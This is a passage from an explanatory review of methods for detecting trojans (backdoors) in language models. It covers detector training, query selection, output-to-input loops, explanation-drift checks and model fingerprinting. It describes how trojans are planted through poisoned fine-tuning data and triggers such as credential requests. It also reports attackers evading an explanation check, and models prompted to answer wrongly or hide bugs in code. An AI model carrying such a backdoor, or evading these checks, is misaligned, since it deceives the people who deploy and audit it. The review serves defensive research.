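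Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the trojaned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and neither the trojaned models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

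An attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's training data therefore cannot use this route to plant a trojan with cryptographic protection. A seller who trains the model and delivers it has no such restriction, and model-level detection is meant to check this kind of supplier. Kaneko's defender also has the model's weights and examples of the trigger, and uses them to work out the rule, not to detect a trojan. A black-box tester starts with no examples of the trigger. A plain 5 × 5 patch is easy to learn from examples, but if the model responded only to that exact patch, the tester would still need millions of queries to find the first example.

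## Can the method be used on language models?

A defender can use part of the method on a language model by sending it a fixed list of questions, turning the answers into numbers and training a detector on them. The joint tuning in MNTD and ULP is harder to transfer, because it depends on numerical outputs, small changes to the input and many trojaned shadow models. Researchers have since chosen questions from a pool, trained detectors on answers to fixed questions and tested language models for trojans in other ways, but none of these studies optimised prompts jointly with a trojan detector.

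### Words cannot change in small steps

A language model splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers, called an embedding. Gradients show how to change an embedding to lower the loss, but the new embedding usually doesn't match any token. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.6, 0.5), and a training step moves a query word from "good" to (0.95, 0.25). The nearest word is still "good", so converting the query back to text undoes the step. Switching to "fine" might raise the loss, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to the starting point. The defender can't try every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

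MNTD's film-review test avoided this problem by tuning embeddings and feeding them directly into the classifier under test, without converting them back to text. It achieved an AUC of 89.2%. Feeding in embeddings requires access to the model's embedding layer, so a customer who can only send text through an API cannot do it. The test was also a favourable case, because all the classifiers used the same fixed embeddings, with 300 numbers per word. Language models from different developers use different embeddings, often of different lengths, so vectors tuned on one model would be useless on another.

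### Turning free text into a response vector

An image classifier returns one number per class, but a language model returns text of any length, and the text can change when the defender repeats the question. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on demand, and batch size can affect the output. A detector could mistake this variation for a difference between models.

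Researchers have turned answers into numbers in several ways. Helm and colleagues pass each answer through a sentence-embedding model, which converts a text into 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Parikh asks for one-word answers and counts them. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) ask yes-or-no questions and record the probability of "yes".

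If the API doesn't return probabilities, the defender can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. For a true probability of 0.5, the estimate from k answers has a standard error of 0.5/√k, or 0.1 for 25 answers. Fifty yes-or-no questions would then take 1,250 queries. Sam and colleagues found that estimates from samples worked about as well as the real probabilities.

One advantage of text over class probabilities is that almost any two language models can answer the same question, and a sentence-embedding model converts both answers into vectors of the same length. Tuned image queries, by contrast, fail on a collection of classifiers whose classes differ.

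### The cost of shadow models

MNTD's 4,096 shadow models per task were small and quick to train. Training thousands of language models from scratch is infeasible for most defenders, but fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Each adapter is about 1 MB, compared with about 3 GB for a full copy of the model, so 4,096 adapters would need roughly 4 GB of storage instead of 12 TB.

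Small research teams can also train trojaned language models. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, trained 120 of them, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a study described below. However, models made by adding adapters to the same base model share nearly all their weights, so a collection of them is less varied than its size suggests. Detectors for image classifiers often failed on unfamiliar architectures, and a detector trained on variants of a single language model could similarly fail on other language models.

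### Choosing queries from a pool

A defender who cannot adjust a question gradually can write many questions and keep the most useful ones. Helm and colleagues select questions using the same table of response distances that they use to estimate r and ρ. The table has a row for each pilot question and a column for each pair of labelled models. Its singular value decomposition gives each question a weight in each of the table's basic patterns. They fit two bell curves to the weights to separate questions with weights near zero from those with larger weights, and keep the latter.

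Here is a small made-up example with two ordinary models, A and B, and a model C that someone has fine-tuned on political questions.

| Question | A and B | A and C | B and C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should pay more tax? | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Is sports betting legal? | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the table is a multiple of one pattern, (0, 1, 1), and the weights are the multiples. The defender keeps the first two questions. Real tables contain several patterns plus noise, and Helm and colleagues decide how many patterns to use by looking for the largest drop in strength from one to the next.

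The calculation finds questions on which the models differ for any reason, because it does not use the class labels. If A and B had very different writing styles, that difference could produce the strongest pattern, and the procedure would select questions that bring out style. Helm and colleagues reduced this risk in one test by drawing the fine-tuning examples for all the models from shared pools. MNTD's joint objective uses the labels, so it rewards a query only if it helps separate trojaned models from clean ones. Using the labels matters more for trojans than for political fine-tuning, because a well-made trojan changes ordinary answers less than an honest developer's choice of training data does.

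### Three auditing tests

Helm and colleagues tested the procedure on three hidden properties, none of which was a trojan.

| Test | Models | Hidden property | Questions designed to reveal it | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 100 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B | Half had political questions and answers in their training data | 100 about politics and government | 100 trivia questions |
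| System prompt | 100 configurations of Mistral Small | Half had an instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches | 100 requests for recommendations | 100 factual questions |
| Retrieval | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B that look up company documents | Half could read confidential finance or staff files | 50 about finance, 50 about staff | 100 about the company in general |

A system prompt is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. In the second test, the two classes' system prompts also differed in details such as the intended audience, but the preference for natural approaches was the only systematic difference.

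To classify a new model, Helm and colleagues averaged the distances between models over all the questions and placed each model at a point in a space of eight to ten dimensions that preserved those distances. They then trained a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, on the points. The table shows the classifier's error rate when the questions were drawn only from those designed to reveal the property. For these figures, they used Ministral 8B in the system-prompt test as well.

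| Questions | Fine-tuning data | System prompt | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 25 | 14% | 13% | 0% |
| 50 | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| 100 | 12% | 4% | 0% |

Ten questions are plenty for the retrieval test, but the system-prompt test needs many more. This may be because a chatbot with access to confidential files can answer questions that the others cannot, while a preference for natural remedies only changes the emphasis of some recommendations.

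A defender would not normally know which questions are revealing, so the selection procedure has to find them. Its choices only partly matched the designed question types. Agreement in the three tests was between 0.15 and 0.18 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random grouping. By a related measure, the procedure put about 70% of questions in the right group, compared with 50% for guessing. The result also depended on the sentence-embedding model, and with one alternative, agreement in the system-prompt test was no better than chance.

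Even this modest agreement helped. In all three tests and at every budget, the error was no higher with the selected questions than with questions drawn from the whole pool, and no lower with the rejected ones. In the retrieval test, ten selected questions brought the error close to zero, while about 20 rejected ones left it above 10%. Part of the disagreement may also come from the designed labels. Helm and colleagues point out that a sports question can reveal political training data, for example by touching on sports betting laws. Still, the designed questions did better than the selected ones in every test, so a defender with a good guess about the hidden property should write questions about it.

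The main difficulty in detecting trojans is the pool of questions. Any question about politics might reveal political fine-tuning, and even the questions designed to be uninformative gave better results than guessing. But a trojan is supposed to affect only inputs that contain its trigger, so if the trigger is rare, the pool may not contain any question that shows a difference. Selection cannot fix this, because it only ranks questions that someone has already written.

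### Fixed questions and a simple detector

Sam and colleagues' method has the same parts as MNTD but does not tune the queries. After a model answers a question, they ask it roughly 50 fixed follow-up questions, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct, and combine the probabilities of "yes" into a response vector, which a linear classifier uses to make the prediction. GPT-4 wrote 40 of the questions.

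In one experiment, some copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had system prompts telling them to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly or to hide bugs in code. The classifier distinguished these copies from normal ones with 87% to 93% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions and 99% to 100% on code. But the instruction was active on every input, so any question could bring out the bad behaviour. A trojaned model would answer the same follow-up questions normally unless they contained the trigger.

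Sam and colleagues suggest that others could optimise the follow-up questions with existing methods for searching over text. They did not try this, partly because they wanted a simple method that works for any task. They also warn that optimised questions might overfit. Overfitting was already a problem for tuned images, even with thousands of shadow models to learn from.

### Feeding a model's outputs back to it

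Two trojan tests for language models from August 2026 use neither tuned queries nor shadow models. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, judge a whole model by sending it an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then using each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They flag the model if any answer contains signs of malicious behaviour. With 20 starting prompts, this takes at most 200 queries per model.

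They tested this on six open-weight models, each in a clean and a trojaned version. The trojaned versions responded to certain requests, such as those for login credentials, by printing the name of a type of attack.

| Model | Parameters | Chains that exposed the trojaned version, of 20 | False alarms on the clean version, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
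| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |

The test caught five of the six trojaned models. Repeating each prompt ten times without feeding back the answers caught only one, Mistral, with a prompt about lost credentials. However, two of the test's five detections depended on a single chain out of 20. If 5% of chains succeed on such a model, a new set of 20 would miss it about 36% of the time. The test also flagged one of the six clean models, Llama-3.2, because its answers happened to mention surveillance, and this clean model set off more alarms than its trojaned version.

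Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, with at most 80 queries per model. Hasan and Hossain recommend this cutoff, but they chose it from the results of the same experiment, so it needs testing on other models.

The largest problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples (1,600 of 2,000) demonstrated the trojan, while Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1% to 3%. This matters because a chain tends to collapse into repeated offers of help after a few steps, and the model then produces something that resembles a user's request. Most of the user requests in these models' fine-tuning data were triggers. One chain that began with a question about the Python programming language reached "i need the database credentials with full access" at step 8, which set off the trojan at step 9. With 1% of examples trojaned, the model would be much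 less likely to produce a trigger. Real malicious output would also be harder to recognise because it wouldn't include the name of the attack.

Hasan and Hossain also summarise two other detectors for whole models, which had better results in their developers' tests. BAIT looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A trojaned model tends to complete the target text once it has the start, so BAIT tries every token as the beginning and extends it with tokens to which the model gives high probability. It had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, but it needs token probabilities. ICLScan puts a few demonstrations of a new trigger into the prompt, among a larger number of normal examples. Trojaned models pick up the new trigger more readily than clean ones. ICLScan was almost perfect with 10 to 20 queries, close to the number MNTD uses, but the defender has to know in advance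 what type of malicious output to look for.

### Checking a classifier's explanations

The other test from August 2026 judges single inputs. Liu and Zou study language models that people use as classifiers, for example to sort news articles by topic, and ask the model for a one-sentence summary along with the label. When a trigger determines the label, the summary often has little to do with the text. They calculate

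drift = 1 − max(word overlap, similarity to the closest clause)

where word overlap is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. Suppose a summary has five content words. If four of them appear in the input and the other measure is lower, the drift is 0.2. If only one does, it is 0.8. The defender calculates the drift for 256 clean inputs and sets the threshold for each label so that about 5% of them would exceed it.

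Liu and Zou fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on five tasks with four types of trigger, using 10% trojaned examples. The AUC here measures how well the check separates triggered inputs from clean ones, rather than how well it separates models. It was at least 0.98 in 37 of the 40 combinations. The lowest was 0.75, for one type of trigger on news articles with Qwen, where the check missed half of the triggered articles. The same trigger was easy to detect with Mistral (0.996). The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs in any combination.

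The check takes one query per input, which can replace the query the user would have sent anyway. It also avoids the problem of finding a rare trigger, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the trojan. However, a service with 100,000 inputs a day could have to review up to 3,700 clean ones daily, and the check gives no information about a model before an attack begins.

The check fails against attackers who prepare for it. Its AUC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57 when Liu and Zou tested it on trojaned news classifiers that also produced plausible explanations. A more thorough check asks the model to quote its evidence, then tests whether the quotes and separate parts of the article lead to the same label. It takes up to 12 queries per input and raised the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67. With a threshold that flags 10% of clean articles, 46% to 63% of the triggered ones still got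 the attacker's label and were not flagged. The suspect model also checks its own evidence, and Liu and Zou suggest that an independent model might do better but would cost more.

### Naming a model from forty one-word answers

Identifying a model takes few queries. Parikh asked 94 language models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers, but each also gives some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. For example, a model that answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell, when most others answer "lavender", is likely to answer "petrichor" again.

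Parikh counts how often each model gives each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up the following score over its answers, for every candidate m, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often m gave that answer before, N is how often it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers to the question across all models, plus one. If N = 6 and V = 20, a candidate that answered "petrichor" all six times gets 6.1/8 (about 0.76) before taking the logarithm, and one that never did gets 0.1/8 (about 0.01). This answer therefore multiplies the first candidate's likelihood relative to the second's by 61.

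| Questions | Correct model, one answer each | Correct model, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. Forty answers are four times as many as MNTD uses, but they distinguish 94 possibilities instead of two and don't require probabilities or tuned inputs.

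Parikh also selected questions from the pool one at a time, always adding the one that most raised the probability assigned to the correct model. To avoid rewarding lucky choices, Parikh selected questions using half of each model's answers and measured accuracy on the other half. Ten selected questions, asked twice, identified 81.1% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. With 20 questions, the figures were 95.8% and 87.9%. Only four of the first ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were the same whichever half was used to select them, because many questions carry similar information.

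Unlike the procedure of Helm and colleagues, this one uses the correct answers to choose questions. A defender with labelled clean and trojaned language models could similarly choose the prompts that most improve a trojan detector, retraining the detector after adding each one. This would be a version of joint tuning without gradients, but the pool of prompts would still need to contain some revealing ones.

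Identifying a known model is easier than finding an unknown trojan for two reasons. First, the defender has samples from every candidate model, including the right one, but can't have samples of a trojan nobody has seen. Second, a model's developer has no reason to hide its typical patterns, so they appear in its answers to ordinary questions and almost every answer helps identify it, whereas an attacker tries to keep a trojaned model's ordinary answers unchanged.

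Parikh's method could still help customers who have tested a model for trojans and want to know whether the provider has since replaced it. In an audit of 96 services offering open models, 92 matched the model they claimed, and one service that claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. The audit cost $7.20. But the method always picks the closest model on its list, and Parikh has not tested whether it can detect when a model is not on the list. If a provider switched to a trojaned copy of the same model, the copy would probably give the same one-word answers and pass as the original.
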